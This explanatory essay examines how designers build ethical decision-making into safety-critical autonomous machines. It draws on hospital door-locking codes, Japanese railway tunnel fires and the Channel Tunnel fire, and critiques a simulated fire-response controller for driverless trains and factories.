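# Building ethical decision-making into autonomous safety-critical systems at the design stage

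## What an ethical layer is and what designers decide in advance

An ethical layer is a part of a machine's control system that checks, ranks or replaces the machine's planned actions using explicit ethical criteria, such as a ban on injuring people or a count of expected casualties. Engineers and philosophers have proposed such layers for driverless trains and cars, automated factories, aircraft and robots. In an emergency, these machines may have only seconds to act, too little time for a person to assess the situation and decide. Their designers therefore have to decide in advance whose safety counts, which rules apply, and when the predicted consequences of obeying a rule justify breaking it.

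Such machines are safety-critical systems. In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), Knight wrote that the term usually means a system whose failure might endanger life, cause heavy economic loss or do extensive environmental damage. For ethical layers, it is more useful to define a safety-critical system narrowly, as one whose failure or wrong action can kill or injure people. The definition includes "wrong action" because a machine can do exactly what its specification requires and still kill someone. Pacemakers and aircraft flight controls are the usual examples. Knight adds less obvious ones, such as London's ambulance dispatch, where a new computerised system stopped working as calls built up on 26 October 1992. Knight sees good reason to think that the delays led to deaths or injuries.

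### A door that unlocks when the alarm sounds

An electrically locked door is also a safety-critical system, and a simple one that shows how many value choices ordinary safety engineering already contains. The owner of a building wants to control who comes and goes, while anyone inside may need to leave in a hurry. ASIS International's *Don't Lock in Fire Code Violations* (2005), written for security managers, identifies access control as the main area of conflict between their profession and fire safety. American codes make free exit the default, partly for historical reasons. ANSI's *Locked Doors* cites the 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire in New York, which killed 146 garment workers, as an example of the danger of locked doors.

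The codes allow some exceptions to that starting point. iDigHardware's *Decoded Fire Protection System Requirements for Special Locking Arrangements* (2026) explains the delayed-egress lock, in which pushing on the door starts a timer and the door opens after 15 seconds, or 30 where the local authority agrees. If the sprinklers or fire detectors activate, or the power fails, the door opens at once. UCSF's *Fire Prevention Design Bulletin #0002* (2026) rules out a stricter lock for ordinary buildings, one that holds the door shut until the fire alarm releases it, because people may have to flee other dangers, such as gas leaks and workplace violence. In setting the 15-second delay, somebody judged that a frightened person could wait that long so that the building's staff would have some notice.

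The trade-off is starker in hospitals. In units such as memory care and maternity, the model codes allow doors that lock patients in, provided the doors unlock when smoke detection or sprinklers activate, when the power fails, or when staff use a switch. In psychiatric and cognitive treatment areas where patients need containment, and in nurseries with a system against child abduction, designers may leave out all those releases, so the doors can stay locked during a fire. All clinical staff must still be able to open them. A code committee had to judge that, for these patients, an open door is more dangerous than depending on a nurse with a key, because measurements of fire or steel could not settle the question.

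US workplace law has the same structure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times. An employer may lock it only in a mental, penal or correctional facility, and only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for getting the occupants out. A condition that cancels or replaces what a rule would otherwise require is called an exception clause. A rule that a burning train must stop immediately needs an exception clause for tunnels.

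The door still has no ethical layer. Its circuit doesn't represent patients or harm. The people who wrote the code book and designed the wiring made the judgement. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan use a scale from the philosopher James Moor that distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its makers built it that way. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount but doesn't represent honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations in its program and calculates with them. Adding an ethical layer turns an implicit ethical agent into an explicit one.

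### From the operator to the designer

Automating a car moves the choice of how to react in a collision from a driver, who has an instant to make it, to an engineer, who has months and can consult colleagues. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, think this may raise the standard that the public expects. People generally do not blame a driver for choosing wrongly under such time pressure, unless the driver was negligent, but they may well expect the engineer to have found a reaction that society accepts.

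Automating a task means specifying many choices that people made without noticing. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, a loosely defined goal whose details a human driver fills in along the way but an autonomous vehicle's system must handle. Menon and Alexander discuss one such detail, where a car should sit in its lane when it is between a truck and a smaller car. Human drivers commonly edge away from the truck. If a developer writes that habit into software, it becomes a policy that favours the car's occupants over the people in the smaller car, on every trip by every vehicle that runs the code. Menon and Alexander argue that the developer must then justify the policy in the safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

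Menon and Alexander do not think lower total risk is enough on its own. They imagine an autonomous vehicle that has fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Fewer people are hurt, but smaller people bear a larger share of the remaining risk. They call this risk transfer and want it explicitly justified even when total risk falls. Consent is also a problem, because pedestrians have not agreed to their share of the risk and mostly do not know what principles the vehicle follows. As one possible remedy, Menon and Alexander suggest making an explanation of those principles part of product certification.

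Responsibility for a bad outcome is also less clear than it was with a human driver. Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, in which neither the machine nor its makers are fully responsible for what the machine did. Formosa and Ryan treat this as a practical problem that a legislature can address by making manufacturers or owners liable, or by requiring all users to have insurance. These rules settle who pays, but Formosa and Ryan concede that they do less for people who want to see a particular person punished.

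Menon and Alexander leave out machines that continue learning in service, which they considered infeasible in the short term. Designers have less control over how such a machine reacts in a particular case, but they still control its underlying values. As Nallur (2020) points out in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, someone must still design the utility function, the numerical score from which the machine learns what counts as good. Designers have little practical guidance for this work. *Consideration of ethical issues*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, sets developers the objective of showing that they have adequately addressed all relevant ethical issues, but its entry under practical guidance is "To be determined."

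### Rules and forecasts

*Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* (Trentesaux and Karnouskos, 2021) distinguishes the "ethical design" of systems, which concerns the conduct of engineers, from the design of "ethical systems", which concerns the behaviour of machines. A researcher who refuses to build a product that discloses personal data is practising ethical design, while a robot with a built-in ban on harming humans is an attempt at an ethical system. Trentesaux and Karnouskos treat good conduct by designers as a precondition and ask how the machine itself should choose, which is the problem an ethical layer addresses.

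An ethical layer can choose between actions in two basic ways. A rule-based (deontological) decision applies a rule fixed in advance, such as a ban on harming humans. An outcome-based (consequentialist) decision compares the predicted results of the available actions. A robot that always minimises the number of casualties, for example, might injure one person to save three.

Rules are predictable, and an inspector can read them before the machine enters service. After an accident, an investigator can compare what the machine did with what it should have done, which helps a court trace responsibility. Rules also suit formal verification, a mathematical check, usually done by computer, that a model of the system has a stated property in every case the model covers.

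Trentesaux and Karnouskos note that nobody can list every situation in an open environment together with the rule for it. Two rules may also apply at once and contradict each other. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, describe a highway where cars must drive at 80 km/h or more but must not exceed 30 km/h on black ice. Ranking the rules by priority resolves this conflict, but not a true dilemma, in which every option overrides some moral principle. Methods that handle conflict through exceptions work only if the designer has thought of all the exceptions. A single rule may also be incomplete. "Emergency stop in case of fire" does not specify exactly when and where a train should stop, which a human driver used to decide.

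A machine that forecasts the results of each action can handle situations that no rule covers. Some designs make these forecasts with a digital twin, a simulation of the system fed with its live data. In the simplest form, for each action, the machine multiplies the harm in each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the lowest total. This requires a measure of harm, a time horizon and a reliable model, and changing any of them can change which action the machine takes.

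Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire starts in a kitchen two corridors away from the 20 patients in the locked hospital ward. If the doors open, there is a 5 per cent chance that one confused patient walks into traffic and dies, or 0.05 expected deaths. If they stay shut, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the fire reaches the ward within two minutes and kills all 20, or 0.02 expected deaths, so the controller keeps them shut. Looking ten minutes ahead instead of two reverses the decision, because the chance of the fire arriving rises to 1 per cent and the expected deaths with the doors shut rise to 0.2. A modest error in the fire model can also change the answer. If the true two-minute chance is 0.3 per cent, keeping the doors shut means 0.06 expected deaths, and the controller should have opened them from the start. The calculation also gives equal weight to a death in traffic and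 a death behind a door that the hospital locked, though a bereaved family might weigh them differently.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos add that forecasts may lead to decisions that society finds unacceptable or that are difficult to explain to experts, which makes it hard to determine legal responsibility after an accident. Menon and Alexander observe that minimising harm fits well with conventional safety criteria but takes no account of who consented to the risk. Many designers therefore combine rules with forecasts. Nallur's survey found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which field, or on how best to implement a given theory in software.

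### Where the layer sits

An autonomous machine typically runs a loop in which sensors measure the surroundings, a planner selects an action that serves the current goal, and motors or valves carry it out. An ethical layer usually sits between planning and acting, with its own access to the sensor data. It can veto an action, rank several, or generate a new one.

A layer that vetoes is often called a governor. It checks each plan the planner produces and either allows or blocks it. This is the easiest design to check, but if the governor blocks every plan, the machine has nothing to do, so the designer must supply a fallback. For an automated vehicle, the fallback is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. Stopping in the wrong place can also hurt people.

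Ranking helps when every available plan breaks some rule, because the layer can pick the plan with the fewest or least serious violations. But the layer can only pick from the plans the planner generates, so it can't select the safest manoeuvre if the planner never generates it.

A layer can also generate actions. It predicts the consequences of the current plan, interrupts the planner and sets a new goal. A robot could then break off a delivery to stop someone from walking into danger. But a bad prediction then starts actions as well as stopping them. Nallur calls the utility functions in one such robot extremely fragile, because a single typing error that still compiles could reverse the robot's priorities. Whichever of these jobs the layer does, it cannot protect a person the sensors missed.

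Designers decide most of this at design time, the period before a system enters service, when they settle its requirements, hardware and software. Run time is when the system is operating. A retrofit is any change to a system already built or in service, including a software update. UCSF warns architects that smoke detectors, sprinklers and extra stairwells are easy enough to plan for at the start but difficult to add at the end of construction. A manufacturer can update the software on a machine it sold years ago, but the update can't add hardware, and a layer that weighs the number of people in each room needs sensors that can count them.

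### Safe machines or moral machines

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) argues against building robots that reason morally without real-time human input. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that plenty of technology can hurt people, and that engineers have always responded with safety features, such as lift door sensors and lawn mower guards, or with limits on where people may use it. In their view, the potential for harm doesn't justify giving a machine moral reasoning, since even a kettle can hurt someone. They argue that a life-and-death setting doesn't require it either. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision. They also object to the word "moral" because it invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. They would call such machines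 safe robots, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a simple appliance such as a kettle or toaster needs only to be safe. But they argue that safety is not enough to guide a machine when doing nothing lets someone come to harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, or when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. If a human cannot decide in time, as in emergency braking, the machine has to follow some ranking of what matters more. A ward door is a harder case than a lift door because someone may suffer if it stays open, which is rarely true of a lift door.

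The disagreement is partly over definitions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for machines whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security, which might exclude a controller that only counts likely casualties. In a joint reply, Anderson, Neely and other machine ethicists (2019) apply it even to implicitly ethical machines, which their makers designed merely to avoid unethical consequences.

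Formosa and Ryan's reply shows that somebody must choose between people, but not that the machine must do so at run time. In the psychiatric ward, a committee made the choice years earlier, so the lock needs no ethical layer. The case for an ethical layer is stronger when the choice depends on facts that nobody can know at design time, such as how many people are in each carriage, where the smoke is going, or whether the way out ahead is clear.

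## Two fires in one railway tunnel: when the rule said to stop at once

Whether a burning train should stop in a tunnel or drive out depends on the circumstances, but until the 1970s Japanese National Railways (JNR) required it to stop immediately. Two night expresses caught fire in the 13.87 km Hokuriku Tunnel in Fukui prefecture while this rule was in force, one in 1969, when the crew broke the rule, and one in 1972, when the crew obeyed it.

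### The Nihonkai, 1969

*The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire from Hokuriku-Tunnel* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) reconstructs the first fire from newspaper reports. On 6 December 1969, the Nihonkai, a sleeper train from Aomori to Osaka, was in the tunnel with about 500 people on board. At 6:18 am, a conductor found a fire in the power car, directly behind the locomotive. Under the rule, the driver should have stopped at once, but he judged that stopping in the tunnel would make it harder to fight the fire and get people out, so he kept going.

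During those minutes, the rest of the crew tried extinguishers, which failed, and moved the passengers in the two nearest cars towards the rear. They also alerted the controllers, who held other trains and called the fire brigade. At about 6:25 the train stopped in the open, 300 m past the exit. The crew uncoupled the power car, and firefighters had put out the fire by about 7:00. No one was killed or injured. JNR disciplined the driver for breaking the rule.

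### The Kitaguni, 1972

The fullest account of the second fire is a doctoral thesis, *国有鉄道時代における鉄道事故の研究* (吉田 [Yoshida], 2016), which draws on JNR's inquiry and the judgment in the criminal trial. The Kitaguni left Tsuruga station at 1:04 am on 6 November 1972 with about 760 passengers and entered the tunnel soon afterwards. Passengers reported a fire in the dining car, the eleventh of fifteen cars. A conductor radioed the driver, who stopped the train at 1:13, 5.3 km into the tunnel and 8.6 km from the exit. At its speed of about 60 km/h, the train would have reached the exit in less than nine minutes.

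The crew emptied their extinguishers to no effect and decided to detach the dining car. Most of them had never uncoupled a car, and they were working in the dark on a slope. They freed the four cars behind the dining car at about 1:34, but smoke drove them back from the coupling in front of it. They pulled the front part of the train 60 m forward with the burning car still attached, and were trying another coupling when the power failed at 1:52.

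The fire's heat had cut the power by softening a plastic gutter on the tunnel roof, which sagged onto the overhead wire and short-circuited it. A driver telephoned to ask for the power to be restored, but the controllers refused because they feared electrocuting people in the tunnel. Yoshida connects the refusal with a fire at Sakuragicho station in 1951, where current flowed into a burning train for about five minutes and more than 100 people died. After that fire, JNR fitted its substations with equipment to cut the supply quickly, a precaution that left an electric train stranded in 1972.

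The Kitaguni had power for 39 minutes after it stopped, more than four times as long as it needed to reach the exit. If it had kept moving, the fire would probably not have heated any one stretch of roof long enough to bring the gutter down.

Several things slowed the escape. The crew's radios did not reach outside the tunnel, so the first message got out 15 minutes after the stop, by a portable telephone that had to be plugged into the wall. JNR kept the tunnel lights off so that drivers could see their signals, and had not told train crews where the switches were. Nine of the thirteen railway staff were with the 98 passengers in the rear part, and only four were with the 663 in front. Gas from the fire overcame and killed 30 people, all from the front part, and another 714 people were injured. The toll would have been higher without the crew of an oncoming express, the Tateyama 3, who had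 stopped at a red signal. When the signal cleared, they moved slowly forward, took about 250 people aboard and backed out of the tunnel.

### Why the second crew stopped

Hisamune and Nakayama argue that the Kitaguni's crew kept to the rule because JNR had punished a driver in 1969 for breaking it in the same tunnel. That is plausible, but it is an inference, since they quote no testimony from the 1972 crew. Yoshida's explanation is simpler. After a fire on another express killed two dining-car staff in 1967, JNR trained its crews thoroughly to stop at once, and this crew did what it had learned. The two explanations are compatible, and neither account shows how much the punishment influenced the crew beyond their training.

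The rule was less absolute than Hisamune and Nakayama make it. Yoshida quotes a 1972 procedure, issued before the fire, that required crews to stop immediately but to avoid stopping in tunnels or on bridges as far as possible. This exception was meant for short tunnels or fires close to an exit, and it gave no distance. A driver with 8.6 km still to go could not tell from it whether to stop at once or try to get out of the tunnel.

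JNR had also been warned. *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*, an entry by Nakao in a database of engineering failures, records that the local fire department repeatedly asked for better precautions and that JNR answered only that it would review them. Yoshida counts three requests, one made after the 1969 Nihonkai fire, and notes that not all of them reached headquarters. JNR treated that fire as a breach of discipline, although it was also the only real test in this tunnel of driving a burning train out.

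### How far the comparison goes

One crew drove out and the other stopped, but the fires differed in too many other ways for the 30 deaths to measure the effect of that choice. The Nihonkai's fire was in a vehicle without passengers at the front of the train, so everyone could move away from it in one direction. The Kitaguni's was in the middle of a fuller train, in a dining car built in 1930 and later refitted with panels that resisted flame but gave off poisonous smoke once alight. It also started in the small hours, when more passengers would have been asleep.

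The sources disagree about how much the first driver risked. Hisamune and Nakayama say the Nihonkai was 4 to 5 km from the exit when the crew found the fire, while Yoshida says it was near the exit. Seven minutes passed between the discovery and the stop, which fits the longer distance better. But if Yoshida is right, driving out was a much easier decision in 1969 than it would have been in 1972.

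Stopping had also worked before. In 1961 the engine of a three-car diesel train caught fire in the 4.3 km Sekihoku Tunnel in Hokkaido. The crew stopped, moved the passengers forward, uncoupled the burning car and drove off with the other two within 17 minutes, without casualties. The Kitaguni's crew tried much the same manoeuvre, but with a longer train, a fire in the middle of it and a locomotive that depended on the overhead wire.

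### The fire tests and the new rule

JNR could not tell from two accidents whether a burning train would hold together long enough to leave a long tunnel, so it set trains on fire in tests. It formed a committee of outside experts in December 1972 and ran a series of increasingly realistic tests over the next two years. Takita (1976), in *Behavior of a Fire on a Running Train*, says the tests aimed to find out how a fire in a car behaves, how effective fire-resistant construction is, and how heat, smoke and gas affect people in the adjoining cars.

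The engineers began by burning stationary cars at the Ofuna works near Tokyo. The fire did not affect the equipment under the floor, which suggested that a burning car could still roll. In August 1973 they burned a moving train in the open, on the Karikachi test line in Hokkaido. The fire spread backwards as the train ran. Smoke reached the cars behind, but wired glass in the connecting doors held back the flames. In October 1974 they ran a burning train through a tunnel on the Miyako line and concluded that a train with a large fire on board could probably keep going and get out.

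The committee concluded from these results that a train with fire-resistant car ends could run on through a tunnel for about 15 minutes or more if the connecting doors and windows were shut. People in front of the fire would be safe, as would people behind it if they were at least two cars away and had closed the doors, windows and vents. At 60 km/h, a train travels 15 km in 15 minutes, slightly more than the length of the Hokuriku Tunnel.

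Takita (1977), in *Research on Prevention of Train Fire*, concludes that a train should proceed if a fire occurs in a tunnel. JNR adopted the same position in December 1975, when it reversed its rule and instructed crews to leave a tunnel before stopping or uncoupling cars. JNR also withdrew the punishment of the Nihonkai's driver.

The 15-minute figure applied only to cars with the right doors and construction, which the Kitaguni's dining car did not have. The committee also noted that diesel trains were built differently and urgently needed their own study.

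The new rule worked in 1988, when an engine caught fire on a diesel excursion train in the 13.5 km Shin-Shimizu Tunnel. The crew drove through that tunnel and the next one, stopped outside and got all 82 passengers off unharmed. It had failed in 1987 in the Ikoma Tunnel near Osaka, where a cable on the tunnel wall caught fire. The driver of a passing train tried to keep going, but the burning cable cut the power, the train halted 787 m further on, and one passenger died.

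### The Channel Tunnel, 1996

Eurotunnel, the operator of the Channel Tunnel, also had a policy of driving burning trains out of the tunnel. On 18 November 1996 a lorry shuttle carrying 31 passengers and three crew entered from France, already visibly on fire. The plan was to drive it through to a siding in England. For the first five minutes the controllers treated the alarm as unconfirmed. Then a warning in the cab indicated a fault that could derail the train, and the driver stopped 19 km into the tunnel, beside a door to the service tunnel.

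The overhead power failed four seconds later. The smoke around the passenger coach was so thick that the crew could not see the door, and the emergency ventilation at first ran with its fan blades set wrongly. Once staff had corrected the blades, the smoke thinned and the people on board crossed into the service tunnel. All 34 were safe there by 22:30, 42 minutes after the train entered. Their injuries were minor.

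Eurotunnel then changed its rule in the opposite direction to JNR. Instead of driving a burning train out, it now brings the train to a controlled stop and evacuates it into the service tunnel. Both changes make sense because the tunnels differ. The Channel Tunnel is 50 km long, and at the 100 km/h limit that the controllers had imposed that night, the shuttle still had about 19 minutes to run. The service tunnel has clean air and can be reached by a passage every 375 m. The Hokuriku Tunnel had no such refuge in 1972. The right place to stop depends on how the tunnel was built, so a general rule for trains can't specify it.

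### The Sekisho Line, 2011

By 2011 the regional companies that succeeded JNR had for decades been telling drivers to leave the tunnel if a train caught fire. On 27 May the Super Ozora 14, a six-car diesel express with 248 passengers, was crossing the mountains of Hokkaido when a pin fell out of the drive gear under its fourth car. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道事故調査報告書 北海道旅客鉄道株式会社 石勝線 清風山信号場構内 列車脱線事故* (2013) describes what followed. Falling parts derailed the train and punctured a fuel tank under the sixth car. The conductor felt violent shaking and asked the driver to stop. The driver, who did not know of a fire, braked at once, and the train stopped in a tunnel only 685 m long, with the exit 484 m ahead.

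The operator, JR Hokkaido, had rules for this situation. A driver was to keep the train moving until it was out of the tunnel, whatever the size of the fire. If the train had already stopped for what seemed to be another reason and the cause turned out to be fire, the driver was to move it out. If the train could not move, the crew were to report this and evacuate the passengers.

According to the radio log, the conductor reported heavy smoke in the rear three cars at 22:00, about four minutes after the stop. A minute later the controllers ordered the train out of the tunnel, and by 22:05 they knew it would not move. At 22:07 the conductor proposed leading people out on foot. The controllers told the crew to keep the doors shut for the time being, since opening them might let in more smoke. At 22:10, suspecting exhaust fumes, they ordered the engines off. The lights went out, the air vents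 opened, as they were designed to do without power, and smoke came in faster. Some passengers climbed down without waiting for instructions. The crew began a guided evacuation only after 22:34. Everyone got out, 79 with minor injuries, and the fire destroyed all six cars.

Nobody in charge had known that the train was on fire. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* (2011), a news report published four days later, attributes much of the delay to a company manual that required staff to see a fire before acting on it. The driver got out to look and saw only smoke. Other Japanese railway companies had no such requirement. JR Hokkaido confirmed the fire at 12:02 am, when the police reported it.

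According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, several passengers in the last car and an attendant saw flames at about the time the train stopped, but the news never reached the driver or conductor. The fire warning in the cab came on at least 17 minutes after the stop. It relied on fuses that melt at 132°C or more, and none was near where the fire probably began.

The board also stresses that the crew and controllers did not realise the train had derailed, which the news report leaves out. They therefore spent time trying to move a train that probably could not move. The company's manuals also differed on whether the crew could order an evacuation or had to wait for the controllers. Hisamune and Fukushi (2012), in *Human Behavior of Fire Accidents in the Railway Tunnel*, count eight manuals that dealt with evacuation, and add that many drivers and conductors did not know the drive-out rule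 well. JR Hokkaido had written down the right fallback but had no reliable way to trigger it.

### What a driverless train would have to encode

Nakao concludes from the 1972 fire that operators cannot blindly follow a manual in an emergency. A driverless train has no operator to depart from the manual. If the Nihonkai had been driverless and programmed with JNR's old rule, it would have stopped in the tunnel too, and JNR would not have had its one piece of evidence that driving out could work. The designer therefore has to build the 1969 driver's judgement into the software.

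On these trains, other alarms competed with the fire rule. In 1996 and 2011 the driver stopped because of a derailment, or a warning of one, and the fire rule was never applied. The same thing happened in 2003, when a passenger set themselves on fire in a tunnel in central Japan. An indicator lamp in the cab went out, the driver's instructions required an emergency stop for that, and the train halted in the smoke. A designer has to decide which alarm takes priority. Always giving priority to fire would be dangerous, because a derailed train at 100 km/h can kill everyone on board. A more promising approach is to let the software choose where to brake as well as whether to, so that the train stops at once for a fault that threatens to wreck it and otherwise waits until it is clear of the tunnel.

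An exception for tunnels is not enough either, because the train has to compare the time it needs to get out with the time it has. If the exit is a distance *d* away and the train can keep up a speed *v*, it should go on only if *d*/*v* is less than *T*, how long it can keep moving while its cars protect the people inside. For the Kitaguni, *d*/*v* was 8.6 minutes. JNR later put *T* at about 15 minutes for well-built cars, but nobody knew *T* for the Kitaguni's dining car.

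The software also needs to know what conditions are like at the stopping place. JR Hokkaido's rules made an exception for the 54 km Seikan Tunnel, where burning trains were to head for a designated stopping point inside. Stopping in the open air can be worse than stopping in a tunnel. In 1956 the driver of a burning train south of Osaka deliberately stopped in a short tunnel, because outside it passengers jumping from the cars might have fallen into a ravine.

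The evidence threshold is the hardest part to set, because false alarms can also do harm. Hisamune and Fukushi recall the Mikawashima accident in Tokyo in 1962, when passengers left a train after a collision and walked along the track, and another train hit them. The accident killed 160 people. The threshold should therefore depend on the action. Moving passengers away from smoke carries little risk, so one alarm or one passenger's call should be enough to start it. Opening the doors in a tunnel requires stronger evidence and proof that other trains have stopped, but it should not require seeing flames. Smoke in three cars at 22:00 was a good reason to prepare an evacuation, whether it came from burning fuel or from an exhaust pipe.

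Finally, the train needs a fallback that starts without anyone's permission when the train cannot move. On the Sekisho Line, about half an hour passed between the report that the train would not move and the guided evacuation. A designer could instead have the evacuation start at a set limit, such as two failed attempts to restart or a fixed number of minutes with smoke in the cars. The evacuation would have to work with the engines or the overhead power off, so the lights, door controls and announcements would need a separate supply, and the vents would have to stay shut. It would also have to work without staff. In 2011, several off-duty railway employees happened to be on board and helped people down into the dark tunnel, but a designer cannot count on that.

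## A controller for a burning train and a burning factory

Railways that rewrote their rules after tunnel fires still decided in advance where a burning train should stop. Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose a controller that would choose the stopping place during the fire, by simulating each possible stop and counting the predicted casualties. They tried the idea on two simulated emergencies: a fire on a driverless train in a tunnel and a pair of fires in an automated factory. They conclude that designers should build ethical behaviour into such machines at the design stage.

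### How the controller chooses

The controller monitors events, such as a fire alarm, and the state of the machine, such as a train's position. A classifier checks each pair of event and state against the situations the designers foresaw, and the result determines how the controller picks its next action.

Most of the time nothing ethical is at stake, and the controller works like a conventional one. A safety filter checks each command and, for example, caps the speed.

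When the designers foresaw the situation and it raises an ethical risk, the controller applies the rules they wrote for it. If the rules permit only one action, the controller takes it. If they permit several, it simulates each and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. If they permit none, it uses simulation to look for the least harmful action. Trentesaux and Karnouskos put rules ahead of simulation mainly for legal reasons.

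When the situation matches nothing on the designers' list, the controller has no rule to apply, so it simulates a set of default behaviours, general reactions the designers prepared for unforeseen cases, and uses the best one.

The controller runs its simulations on a digital twin, so it can compare only the options it has time to test, using the data it has. Trentesaux and Karnouskos accept that its choice may not be the best possible.

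Before carrying out an action chosen by simulation, the controller logs how it reached the decision and what data it used, so that an investigator can later reconstruct the choice. Engineers also review the unfamiliar cases in the log. They confirm or correct what the controller did, add the situation to the classifier's list, and send the update to every machine in the fleet. These updates reduce the need for default behaviours, which Trentesaux and Karnouskos want the controller to use as rarely as possible.

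This design depends heavily on the classifier, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos do not say how it would work. An unknown situation is fairly safe if the classifier recognises it as unknown. But if the classifier mistakes two fires for one, the controller applies the rule for a single fire and may never run a simulation. The default behaviours also have to suit the emergency, so the designers must foresee what kind of emergency it will be, though not its details. The defaults in the factory example are all ways of leaving a burning building, which would be the wrong response to a cloud of toxic gas outside.

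Learning from the log would be slow. *What Will Happen Next* (2026), a paper on forecasting how emergencies develop, points out that emergencies are too rare for models to learn their patterns well, and tries to make up for this with cases from other fields. The log also contains a real outcome only for the action the controller took. If a train drives out of a tunnel and everyone survives, the engineers still do not know whether stopping would have been just as safe.

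Every new rule also changes an already approved system. *A Vision of Applied Ethics in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* warns that industrial systems whose knowledge evolves are harder to validate. Trentesaux and Karnouskos suggest using formal methods to check that the rules permit at least one action in every situation on the list. That check would not show that the permitted action is good.

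### Ninety passengers in a tunnel

For the simulated train, the designers have foreseen a fire in a tunnel and written three rules: stop immediately, stop at the end of the tunnel, or stop 300 m beyond the end, which is also where the Nihonkai stopped in 1969. The train can obey only one, so the rules serve as a list of permitted actions, and the controller uses simulation to choose among them.

The digital twin runs in NetLogo, a program for simulating large numbers of simple agents. The twin starts from the passengers' positions, the train's location and condition, and a map of the line. For an immediate stop, it opens the doors at once and tracks the passengers as they look for safe spots in the tunnel while the fire spreads. For a later stop, it keeps the doors shut while the fire spreads and the passengers move through the coaches, until the train stops and they can get out.

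The table gives the results for the train and for the factory, which the next part describes.

| Case | Option | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 90 passengers | Stop immediately | 63 | 27 |
| | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| | Stop 300 m beyond the end | 83 | 7 |
| Factory, 37 workers | Sound the alarm and open all doors | 28 | 9 |
| | Alarm, with advice to use the west exit | 32 | 5 |
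| | Alarm, with advice to use the east exit | 12 | 25 |
| | Alarm, with advice to use the north exit | 21 | 16 |

The controller therefore stops the train at the end of the tunnel. Trentesaux and Karnouskos take the result to mean that the train should leave the tunnel but not go much further. They give a single figure for each option, with no range from repeated runs, and a difference of one passenger in 90 is too small to show which of the two later stops is better. If a road reaches the line 300 m further on, the fire brigade might well prefer the train to stop there.

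The difference between 27 casualties and 6 is much larger, but it comes from a crude model that counts passengers as dead if the temperature passes a threshold and as saved otherwise. The model leaves out gas, which killed the passengers of the Kitaguni. Trentesaux and Karnouskos themselves give choking as a danger of stopping in a tunnel. Adding smoke could change the result in either direction, because it would harm both people walking along a tunnel and people shut in a coach near the fire while the train keeps going.

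Trentesaux and Karnouskos describe their fire model as simple and unrealistic and their simulated people as purely reactive, and they warn against taking the numbers literally. The train in their simulation also never breaks down on its way to the chosen stop.

### Thirty-seven workers and two fires

The factory case is meant to show what happens in a situation the designers did not anticipate. An automated plant manages the building and the production, and it tracks where its workers are. Two fires start at the same time, perhaps because of sabotage or an electrical overload on two machines. The designers prepared only for a single fire, so the controller falls back on its default behaviours.

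The conventional response is to sound the alarm and open all the doors. Workers head for the nearest exit, and some are trapped because they cannot tell that a fire is in the way. Nine of the 37 die. The other default responses also advise workers to use a particular exit. The west exit gives the best result, with five deaths, so the controller sends everyone there.

Recommending either of the other two exits is much worse than giving no advice. A controller that picked an exit at random would lead to about 15 deaths on average, compared with nine with the plain alarm, so guidance helps only if the forecast behind it is good.

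The simulation assumes that all the workers obey, but a worker standing beside the east door might not follow a loudspeaker instruction to walk across a burning factory. Each default also sends all 37 people to the same door. The plant tracks everyone's location, so it could direct people on different sides of a fire to different exits, which might save more than 32 people. The controller never tests this because the designers did not include it among the defaults.

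Two simultaneous fires are also not very hard to foresee. Safety engineers routinely use a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team applies prompts such as "more", "less" or "late" to each part of a design. Applying "more" to "fire" leads directly to this case. Rainer and Menon (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, propose HAZOP-based techniques for finding ethical hazards and argue that the work needs creativity and collaboration. Better analysis at design time would reduce the number of unknown situations but never eliminate them.

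### Where the gain comes from

Trentesaux and Karnouskos argue that more people may die if designers leave out ethical mechanisms, and they cite the machines with such mechanisms saving 84 passengers instead of 63 and 32 workers instead of 28. But in each comparison, the machine with ethical mechanisms has several options and the other has only one. A fixed rule to stop at the end of the tunnel, similar to one Japanese National Railways adopted in 1975, would also have saved 84 passengers, without a digital twin or sensors to locate them. The 21 extra survivors in the train case therefore come from having a better option available, not from choosing it at run time.

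Choosing an action at run time can reduce casualties below those of the best fixed rule only if the best action differs between fires. The best fixed rule is to always take the action with the lowest average casualties over all fires. A controller with a perfect simulator would take the action with the lowest casualties in each fire, so its average can never be higher than the fixed rule's, and is the same if one action is always best. Trentesaux and Karnouskos simulated only one fire scenario for each machine, so their results cannot show how often the best action changes.

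Suppose that in four fires out of five, 6 people die if the train drives to the end of the tunnel and 27 die if it stops at once, and that in the fifth the figures are reversed. These frequencies are invented. If the train always drives on, an average of 10.2 people die per fire. With a perfect simulator to choose the action, the average is 6, but if the simulator picks the wrong action in one fire out of five, it is 10.2 again. The simulator therefore improves on the fixed rule only if it is right in more than four fires out of five.

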